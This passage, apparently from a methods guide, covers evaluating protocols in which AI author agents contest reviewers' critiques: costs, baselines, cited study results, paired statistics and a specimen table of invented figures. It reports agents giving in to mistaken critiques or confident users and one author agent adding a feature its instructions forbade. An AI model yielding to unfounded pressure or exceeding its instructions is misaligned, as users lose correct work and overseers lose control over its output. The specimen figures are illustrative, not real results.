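Total tokens can grow much faster than the number of rounds because each agent may reread everything said so far. By the PACE formula, if two agents both speak in every round and half the tokens in a single attempt are output, a three-round dispute uses the same number of tokens as 12 independent attempts, and a six-round dispute uses the same number as 42. Providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed, so the experimenter should record those tokens separately.

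*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates between small models with nine independent attempts by one model. Both methods generated about the same amount of text, but the debates used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long. Independent attempts can run in parallel, whereas a rebuttal has to wait for the critique.

A test call may be expensive, but it can replace a lot of argument. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. A single empirical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

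The PACE list omits human attention, which is often the scarcest resource. Studies of reviewing without a right of reply suggest that mistaken reports use it up quickly. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. The tools wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 70.2% of genuine references, so for every 1,000 genuine references, a person would have to investigate between 43 and 702 false alarms. The tool with the fewest false alarms caught only 22% of the invented references. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program, closed their reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

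A contest can save human attention by filtering out mistaken critiques, or use more of it by sending every deadlock to a person. The experimenter should therefore record the minutes people spend on each task, including time spent reading disputes that the agents settled themselves.

### Contests that only buy extra attempts

A contest gives the author more chances to get the work right, and this alone can improve the results. The clearest demonstration is *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a study of code repair without a reviewer agent. Verma gave small models 378 programming tasks and allowed up to eight retries after a failure. In one condition, the model started again without seeing its failed program. In another, it saw the program and a notice that it was wrong. In a third, it also saw which input had failed and how.

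| Model | No retry | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

The test output seems to have raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 points compared with no retry, but compared with fresh attempts it lowered the score by 6.1 points and used twice as many output tokens. Models that saw their failed program often wrote almost the same program again.

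Stronger models may make better use of feedback. Seeing the failed program hurt performance less as the models improved. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) reports that, on another set of coding tasks, repair with error messages matched or beat fresh attempts for three of four models. Repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. But the two methods differed in how randomly the models chose their words, so the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

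Research on debate between agents also shows how much the baseline matters. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined 123 published comparisons in which a team of agents beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts and combine them. Six of the nine studies he drew on were sceptical audits, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) matched the token budgets of debate and voting over independent attempts in 980 settings, and found that voting did at least as well in 93% of them.

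PACE has a useful rule for such comparisons. To credit a protocol with a gain, the experimenter must compare it with a baseline that uses at least as much of the resource in question. To rule out a gain, it is enough that a baseline using no more does equally well. For contest protocols, three baselines are particularly informative:

| Baseline with the same budget | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
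| The author works alone, making fresh attempts or revising without a critique | More attempts produced the gain |
| The author receives the critique and spends the rest of the budget on thinking and tests, but cannot reply | The critique and the extra computation produced the gain, not the right of reply |
| The author contests critiques taken from other tasks | Any challenge would have produced the gain |

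All of them should have the same access to tests as the contest. Using fresh attempts also requires a way to choose the final answer. Voting works for numerical answers but not for patches or reports, so for those a model can read all the attempts in one further call and pick the best.

Real critiques can do little better than irrelevant ones, and sometimes worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama-3.1-8B debate multiple-choice questions, then replaced their messages with messages about other questions. Accuracy was 56.7% with the real messages and 55.0% with the irrelevant ones. In a puzzle that gave each agent different evidence, accuracy was 18.2% with the real messages and 24.8% with the irrelevant ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

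The best direct evidence for a right of reply lacks an equal-budget baseline. *DIAGPaper* reports that removing the author agent lowered the system's F1 score for finding valid weaknesses from 50.2 to 45.2. The author agent filters out about 60% of the weaknesses the reviewers allege, so it probably does something useful. But removing it also removed all the computation spent on the dispute. A reviewer that used the same number of tokens to recheck its own list might have done as well.

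### A precise reviewer that the team ignored

The most detailed accounting of critiques and costs comes from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*. They gave 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems to teams built from one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and compared four arrangements:

- One agent answers once.
- One agent submits up to three answers.
- In a pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes a solution, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back.
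- In a group discussion, three peers criticise a shared answer, and all of them must approve it before submission.

The pipeline and the group could also submit up to three answers. After a failed submission, a verifier that knew the right answer gave a hint without revealing the answer. The executor could ignore the reviewer, and peers could reject each other's corrections, though neither arrangement was a full contest protocol.

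| Arrangement | Right on first submission | Right in the end | Tokens per problem | Verifier calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,385 | 1.00 |
| One agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,123 | 1.69 |
| Pipeline | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,351 | 2.19 |
| Group discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,499 | 1.35 |

The group discussion was the most accurate, and it made 0.84 fewer verifier calls per problem than the pipeline. Its higher success rate explains only about 0.1 of that difference, so the pipeline probably also called the verifier at points other than its final submissions. After a failed first submission, the group and the single agent each succeeded on the next one 37% of the time. On the two easiest of the ten difficulty levels, working in a team added at most about 2 points. On levels 6 to 9, the pipeline gained about 10 to 16 points over the single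 agent with retries, and the group gained about 14 to 20.

The pipeline did worse than the group even though its reviewer was more reliable:

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of objections that concerned a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Share of wrong answers that drew an objection | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Answer changed after a useful critique | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Answer changed after a mistaken critique | 19.9% | 64.8% |
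| Answer repaired after a useful critique | 5.1% | 28.6% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the gap in uptake of useful critiques, 33.6% against 93.5%. By itself, this measure would give a perfect score to an author that changed its answer after every objection. The group looks much worse on uptake of mistaken critiques, which they report only in an appendix. It changed 64.8% of the right answers that drew an objection, compared with 19.9% in the pipeline. The agents evidently undid many of these changes, because the group still ended up with the right answer in 70.8% of such cases, compared with 92.1% for the pipeline.

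If every objection to a wrong answer counts as valid, whatever reason the reviewer gave, the pipeline has a WA of 0.20 and a WR of 0.66. The group has a WA of 0.65 and a WR of 0.07, close to Comply's rates. The group is far more compliant, but it also distinguishes valid from invalid critiques better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.64 against the pipeline's 0.57 and a d′ of 1.13 against 0.42.

At each reviewer's own precision, the pipeline mishandled about 60% of objections and the group about 27%. Accepting every objection from the pipeline's reviewer would have mishandled only 14%, but the executor rejected most of the valid ones.

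The pipeline had low uptake, and even when it changed an answer after a useful critique, the new answer was right only 15% of the time, compared with 31% for the group. At that rate, the pipeline would have fixed about 14% of the wrong answers if it had matched the group's uptake, half as many as the group.

Yang and colleagues tried three ways to improve the pipeline. One of these, requiring the executor to begin by acknowledging the critique, reduced final accuracy to 82.5% and uptake of useful critiques to between 17% and 20% (the paper gives two figures). The executor could satisfy the instruction with one sentence and leave the answer unchanged, which is another reason not to score replies.

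Putting the critique directly in the executor's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%. The researchers see this as a sign that more direct delivery improves uptake. The evidence for that is weak, because uptake was 23% to 25%, which is higher than in the acknowledgement variant but lower than the original pipeline's 33.6%. At least part of the accuracy gain must have come from something else, perhaps better answers before the review.

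Allowing more rounds of review also raised final accuracy to 86.3%, but it used about 557,000 tokens per problem. The share of right answers lost after mistaken objections more than doubled, from 8.3% to 18.3%.

A smaller run with another model, Gemma 3 27B, reversed the ranking. On 835 problems, the pipeline reached 65.6% accuracy and the group 58.7%, slightly below the single agent with retries at 60.5%. The group's uptake of useful critiques was far higher, at 74.2% against 9.2%, so high uptake does not guarantee accuracy. The results for this run don't include the uptake of mistaken critiques, which might have explained the reversal.

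The study has no baseline that used as many tokens as the teams. The single agent with retries used about an eighth of the pipeline's tokens, so under the PACE rule its lower accuracy is not evidence that review helped. One agent could have answered each problem about 22 times and taken a vote with the tokens the pipeline used, or about 34 times with those the group discussion used.

The number of extra tokens used per additional problem solved also depends on the baseline. It was 1.34 million for the pipeline and 1.84 million for the group relative to a single answer, but about 5.5 million for both relative to the single agent with retries, which is the realistic alternative. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, and with free verifier calls, either team would be worth paying for only if a wrong final answer cost more than about $5.50.

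Expensive verifier calls favour the group discussion. Yang and colleagues calculate each method's cost by adding the price of its verifier calls to the tokens it uses, then dividing by the share of problems it solves. The group becomes cheaper than the pipeline when one call costs as much as about 210,000 tokens, and cheaper than the single agent at about 990,000. A call might easily cost that much if it runs a laboratory experiment, but not if it runs a few unit tests.

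### When to contest a critique and when to remove the reviewer

Suppose a missed defect costs $40 and a mistaken change costs $10 on average. The reviewer costs $0.40 per task and raises a critique on one task in five, so each critique costs $2. Contesting a critique adds $1. Without a reviewer there are no mistaken changes and no running costs, but every defect the reviewer would have reported stays in the work.

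| Valid share | Comply | Contest | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $7.60 | $5.15 | $4.00 |
| 20% | $7.20 | $5.80 | $8.00 |
| 50% | $6.00 | $7.75 | $20.00 |

Removing the reviewer is cheapest if fewer than 13% of its critiques are valid. Contest is cheapest from 13% to 33%, and Comply is cheaper than Contest above that. Stand firm is never cheapest if its disputes cost the same as Contest's. If disputes were free, Contest's upper limit would be 43%, so the one-dollar price makes Contest more expensive than Comply for reviewers with 33% to 43% valid critiques.

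Contesting is worth its price only if

extra running cost < (1 − π) × H × 0.45 − π × M × 0.15,

where 0.45 and 0.15 are the differences between the two protocols' error rates. The right-hand side can never exceed 45% of H. If a mistaken change costs $10, a dispute that costs more than $4.50 is a waste of money even when every critique is wrong. If the critique only asks for a new variable name, which takes a few cents to change and to change back, the author should simply comply.

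Removing a reviewer is easiest to justify when it rarely produces a useful critique, since the team pays for every review, including those that produce no critique. The weakest reviewer in Tanveer's experiment doubled the token cost and changed none of the 100 answers. Before removing a reviewer, though, a team should check whether the protocol ignores valid critiques, as Yang and colleagues' pipeline did, because that can make a good reviewer look worthless.

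The cost of human time can affect the decision more than the cost of tokens. If one dispute in ten goes to an engineer at $15 per dispute, contesting costs another $1.50 per critique. Unless the engineer's rulings lower the error rates, Contest is then the cheapest option only when between 18% and 19% of critiques are valid.

The team can avoid much of this expense by contesting only the critiques that a cheaper check cannot settle. Kim and colleagues took a similar approach to checking references. A rule-based program checked each entry and passed only the unresolved ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the combination caught 99% of invented references and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones. The model alone caught 92% and wrongly flagged 16%. The researchers developed the program alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

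For code, a test is usually the cheaper check. When 20% of critiques are valid, Contest costs $3.80 per critique, of which $2.80 comes from its mistakes and $1 from the dispute. A test that always gave the right verdict would therefore be the better choice at any price below $3.80, provided the author always followed the verdict.

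## Running the comparison and judging whether a difference is real

An experimenter should make most of the decisions in a comparison of contest protocols before the first run. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the standard of validity, the cost of each kind of error, the share of valid critiques to assume, and the smallest difference between protocols that would matter.
2. Save the work and the critiques, and label every critique. Set some tasks aside for developing prompts, and leave those tasks out of the final comparison.
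3. Run every protocol on every remaining item, each time in a new conversation, with the same models, tools and budget. Add the control runs without a critique and the equal-budget baselines.
4. Score the changes to the work without knowing which protocol produced them.
5. Report the wrongful acceptance rate (WA) and the wrongful rejection rate (WR) with counts and intervals, and only then balanced accuracy, expected error and expected cost.
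6. Repeat the comparison on a smaller scale with a reviewer that can answer back.

One check that takes little effort is to run the same protocol twice under two names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test that compares two samples from one model. If the analysis regularly shows a significant difference between two runs of the same protocol, its error bars are too narrow.

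Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, followed a similar plan with simulated users in place of reviewers. They selected questions that each model answered consistently, challenged right and wrong answers with the same statements, and replayed identical conversations under three system prompts. One prompt told the model to change an answer only if a recheck or checkable evidence supported the change. When mistaken users claimed expertise, this prompt reduced the share of conversations in which Llama 3.3 70B gave in from 97% to 11%. But when users claiming expertise were right, it also reduced the share of corrections the model accepted from 99% to 38%, which a test with only mistaken users would have missed.

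### Adding a live stage

Frozen critiques give every protocol the same test, but they cover only the opening of a dispute, because later replies have to fit what the author has said. For example, the author might ask which input crashes its averaging function, and the saved reply might criticise an edit that a different author made in an earlier run. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) avoids recorded follow-ups for this reason.

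Saved replies can also affect the result. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) chose tasks on which one model had passed and another had failed in live conversations with a simulated user, then gave each model the user's messages from the other model's conversation. The model that had failed now passed 46% of the time, and the model that had passed now failed 54% of the time. Replaying messages from a model's own earlier conversation changed the verdict only 3.6% of the time. The effect would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks, where the two models often get the same result.

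The experimenter should therefore keep the work and the opening critique fixed, and let a reviewer agent write the rest of its side live. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing systems that choose which model answers each message, has a similar pair of tracks, one that replays recorded conversations and one that starts from a fixed task and lets a simulated user respond.

In the live stage, every protocol should use the same reviewer model with the same knowledge of the work. The main score should still be based on the opening critique. If the reviewer withdraws a valid critique after a bad rebuttal, this counts as a wrongful rejection because the defect stays in the work. New critiques raised during the argument need their own labels and a separate count, because they will differ between protocols.

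The experimenter should also record the round in which the author gives in. Basta and colleagues had users press their point over several turns. In 55 of 56 combinations of model, type of pressure and whether the user was right, models were most likely to concede at the first challenge. This suggests that a frozen opening catches many of the errors. But those users read from a list of statements that contained no arguments, while the adaptive users in Tang and colleagues' experiment kept winning models over in later turns.

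### Comparing protocols critique by critique

Since every protocol faces the same critiques, the analysis can compare their decisions on each one. Suppose Protocol A accepts 25 of 100 invalid critiques and Protocol B accepts 15. Both accept 12 of them, A alone accepts 13, and B alone accepts 3.

McNemar's test uses only the 16 critiques on which the protocols disagree. If the protocols were equally prone to wrongful acceptance, either one would be equally likely to have wrongly accepted each of these critiques. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3, in either direction, would then be 0.021.

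In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) show that this exact version of the test is too cautious. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the p-value and here gives 0.013. In the 9,595 scenarios they examined, each with up to 100 pairs, the mid-p test's false positive rate never exceeded the nominal 5%.

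An unpaired test of the same totals, 25 and 15, gives p = 0.075. Pairing helps when both protocols tend to fail on the same critiques. If only 5 critiques had been accepted by both protocols, with 20 accepted by A alone and 10 by B alone, the mid-p value would be 0.07, and pairing would have gained almost nothing.

The experimenter should run the test separately on invalid and valid critiques. Four protocols give six pairs to compare on two kinds of error, which makes twelve tests, and one or more may well come out significant by chance. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by twelve, the next by eleven, and so on. The 0.013 above would become about 0.15 if it were the smallest, so it is best to name one main comparison in advance.

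Even a large test can fail to separate models with close scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on a test of 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so could not run a paired analysis, which might have separated more of the neighbours. The evalci software is free and calculates the intervals, paired tests and corrections described here.

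Two protocols may differ even when the measured difference between them is not significant. A researcher might report that a protocol lowers WA "without raising WR" because the rise in WR was not significant, but with few valid critiques, even a large rise would not be significant. To support the claim, the researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points, and check that the whole interval for the change in WR lies below it.

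### Several critiques of one task

The three patches to the averaging function produce twelve critiques but only one independent task. An author that misreads the specification may mishandle several of them for the same reason. If a task has m critiques and the author's errors on them have a correlation of ρ, then n critiques carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. With four critiques per task and a correlation of 0.3, 250 critiques are worth about 130.

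The size of this effect varies between tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for language-model tests that ask several questions about each passage of text. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on one test and raised it by only 10% on another.

The usual remedy is to resample whole tasks. Tasks are drawn at random with replacement, each with all its critiques and runs, and the scores are recalculated. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores is the confidence interval. Basta and colleagues did this with 2,000 resamples of whole questions. The ordinary McNemar test assumes independent pairs, so it is suitable only if each task has one critique.

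Repeated runs of the same critique are not independent either, but averaging them reduces noise. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, averaging four runs per question halves the variance. Making the model answer less randomly is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour under test. Averaged scores are no longer yes or no, so the experimenter should analyse them by resampling instead of with McNemar's test.

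### How many critiques a test needs

For an unpaired test, the number of critiques each protocol needs is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the two error rates. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. To tell an error rate of 15% from one of 25%, n is 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.1875) / 0.01, or about 250. This applies to each kind of error separately, so the test needs about 250 invalid critiques for WA and another 250 valid ones for WR.

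| Error rates to tell apart | Critiques per protocol |
|---|---|
| 15% and 60% (WA of Contest and Comply) | about 15 |
| 5% and 20% (WR of Comply and Contest) | about 75 |
| 15% and 25% | about 250 |
| 15% and 20% | about 900 |

A paired test can use fewer critiques. If two protocols with error rates of 15% and 25% disagreed on 16% of critiques, as in the first example above, about 125 shared critiques would be enough. If they disagreed on 30%, the test would need about 235. A small pilot can show which disagreement rate is closer to the true one. All these numbers are based on one critique per task.

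Small cells are weak evidence even when the result looks good. Bui's test on finished reports contained only 25 valid corrections, and agents using Thinking-in-Bets made 23 of them. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 74% to 99%, so outcome-level WR could be from 1% to 26%. With 230 successes in 250, the interval would be about 88% to 95%. Even a perfect score needs an interval, since a protocol with no errors in 25 cases could still have a true error rate of almost 14%.

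### Adversarial Review

Two published contest designs show what a single score can leave out. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill have a critic dispute the reviewer's findings before the author edits its code. The critic checks whether each alleged bug is real and whether the reviewer missed any. The two argue for up to five rounds, and then the author, which cannot dispute any critique, has to revise the code according to the review they agreed on. The process repeats until the reviewer finds no flaws and the critic agrees immediately.

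Qiu and Gill tested the protocol on 105 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for every agent. The strongest competitor, MARS, has three independent reviewers and another agent that combines their reviews.

| Method | Agents | All tasks passed | Hard tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
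| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| Reviewer and critic | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

The lead over MARS is about five tasks, 91 against 86. The paper reports neither error bars nor which tasks the two methods differed on. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is roughly 3.5 points, so a five-point lead could easily be due to chance. The lead would be significant under the mid-p test only if the new protocol passed every task that MARS passed. The ten-point lead over unreviewed code is more convincing.

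On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the protocol passed 75.2%, compared with 72.6% for MARS and 71.6% for a single agent. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens as the single agent. Its lead over the single agent is 18 issues, or slightly less than two standard errors by the same rule. The lead would be significant in a paired test if the two methods got different results on fewer than about 84 issues. The paper could easily have reported how many issues they differed on.

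Pass rates are also a poor measure of the two kinds of error. Suppose the author's first drafts on LiveCodeBench passed 81 tasks, like the unreviewed code. The protocol could have reached 91 by repairing 10 failures and damaging nothing, or by repairing 16 and breaking 6 programs that worked. Two cases from SWE-bench Verified suggest that both repair and damage occur. In one, the critic corrected the reviewer's diagnosis, and the resulting patch was the only one to pass among the three methods. In the other, the reviewer asked about a use of the code that the issue did not mention, and the critic let the question stand. The author added a feature to handle that use, although its instructions forbade extra features, and the patch failed, while the single agent's smaller patch passed.

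To measure WA and WR, the researchers would need to label every critique that either agent raised as valid or invalid and track what happened to it. WA would be the share of invalid critiques that survived the argument and led to an edit. WR would be the share of valid critiques that the two agents dropped or that had no effect on the author's revision. Running the hidden tests before and after each revision would also give the repair and damage rates.

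Qiu and Gill also tested the reviewer and critic without an author on *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), a collection of 350 proposed code changes with human reviewers' comments. A judge model compares an AI reviewer's comments with the human ones. The reviewer and critic scored an F1 of 0.457 on 100 changes, the worst of four methods. The other three scored between 0.495 and 0.503.

In one failure, the wrong side seems to have won the contest. The reviewer approved a change, and the critic raised a bug that the researchers confirmed by hand. The reviewer answered confidently without citing any code, and the critic gave in. The final review omitted the bug, though MARS caught it.

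Qiu and Gill then revised the prompts. The critic now had to say whether it was citing code that contradicted a finding or only had doubts about it. The reviewer had to answer doubts with code that confirmed or refuted the bug. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five results.

The paper does not report testing the revised prompts on fresh items. It gives a sample of 100 changes both times, and the failures that led to the revision came from the same benchmark, so the new prompts may suit those 100 changes better than others. Testing on the 250 remaining changes in Kumar's collection could have settled the question. The other methods did not go through a comparable round of revision. The coding results above come from the original prompts, so no single version of the protocol achieved both the 87% and the 0.533.

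Even on fresh items, a higher F1 would not show whether the revised agents had kept more real bugs or dropped more imaginary ones. A correct comment that no human reviewer made can also lower the score, although Kumar's judge has a separate label for such comments. The missing counts are how many real bugs either agent raised at any point and how many of those reached the final review, along with the same two counts for imaginary bugs.

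### DIAGPaper

In *DIAGPaper*, an author agent argues back in defense of a human-written paper, and the system produces a list of weaknesses instead of a revised paper. One agent reads the paper and chooses the questions a review should ask. A separate reviewer agent takes each question and lists specific weaknesses. The author agent rates every weakness as fully valid, partly valid or invalid, and rates how well the text of the paper supports it. The system drops any weakness whose combined score is still below 0.4 when the argument ends.

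For example, 12 reviewer agents raised 36 weaknesses in a paper on language models for antibodies, and 14 were kept. One complaint was that the paper had not tried other training objectives. The author agent pointed to the passage that justified its choice of objective and to the supporting experiments, and the complaint was dropped with a score of 0.32.

The final lists scored an F1 of 50.2 out of 100 against the comments that area chairs had marked as valid in ReviewCritique. The best competitor, GPT-4o working alone, scored 46.2. Removing the author agent lowered the score by 5 points, while removing either of the other main parts lowered it by less than 2.

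These results do not show how many of the weaknesses the author agent removed were valid, because nobody labelled them. Suppose human reviewers listed 60 real weaknesses, and the reviewer agents raised 50 of them along with 50 invalid ones. Without a contest, F1 would be 0.63. An author agent that kept 35 valid and 5 invalid weaknesses would raise it to 0.70, with a WR of 30% and a WA of 10%. One that kept all 50 valid weaknesses and 33 of the invalid ones would also score 0.70, with a WR of zero and a WA of 66%.

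Three doctoral students checked 50 weaknesses that matched no human comment. They judged 88.9% of those from DIAGPaper valid, the same share as for another system, Reviewer2. But the 50 came from five systems, about ten each, so the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. All of them had also survived the contest, so they can't be used to estimate wrongful rejection.

ReviewCritique could supply the missing counts. The researchers could have given its valid and invalid review segments directly to the author agent. The agent's WA would be the share of invalid segments it let through, and its WR would be the share of valid segments it removed. Both sets are large enough for a useful estimate, provided the analysis resamples whole papers, since the segments come from only 100 papers. Repeating the calculation with cut-offs above and below 0.4 would show the trade-off between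 the two errors.

### A specimen results table

The table below shows invented results for Comply and Contest, each tested on the same 300 invalid and 300 valid critiques, with one critique per task. Four fifths of accepted valid critiques are assumed to lead to a repair, and one fifth of wrongful acceptances are assumed to cause damage. The expected cost uses the earlier prices of $40 for a missed defect and $10 for a mistaken change. Brackets show 95% intervals, and the last column compares the protocols critique by critique.

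Contest clearly makes fewer mistakes if a fifth of the critiques are valid. If four fifths are valid, the interval for the difference includes zero, so this test does not show which protocol is better. A real table should also have columns for the equal-budget baselines and rows for human time and for exchanges that ended without a decision. The live stage needs its own table.

| Measure | Comply | Contest | Contest minus Comply |
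|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid critiques accepted (WA) | 180 of 300, 60% (54 to 65) | 45 of 300, 15% (11 to 19) | −45 points (−51 to −39) |
| Accepted under this protocol only | 141 | 6 | |
| Valid critiques refused or without effect (WR) | 15 of 300, 5% (3 to 8) | 60 of 300, 20% (16 to 25) | +15 points (+10 to +20) |
| Refused under this protocol only | 5 | 50 | |
| Defects repaired after valid critiques | 228 of 300, 76% | 192 of 300, 64% | −12 points (−17 to −7) |
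| Work damaged after invalid critiques | 36 of 300, 12% | 9 of 300, 3% | −9 points (−13 to −5) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.675 (0.64 to 0.71) | 0.825 (0.79 to 0.86) | +0.15 (+0.11 to +0.19) |
| Mistakes per 100 critiques, 20% valid | 49 | 16 | −33 (−38 to −28) |
| Mistakes per 100 critiques, 80% valid | 16 | 19 | +3 (−1 to +7) |
| Running cost per critique | $2.00 | $3.00 | +$1.00 |
| Expected cost per critique, 20% valid | $7.20 | $5.80 | −$1.40 (−$2.01 to −$0.79) |
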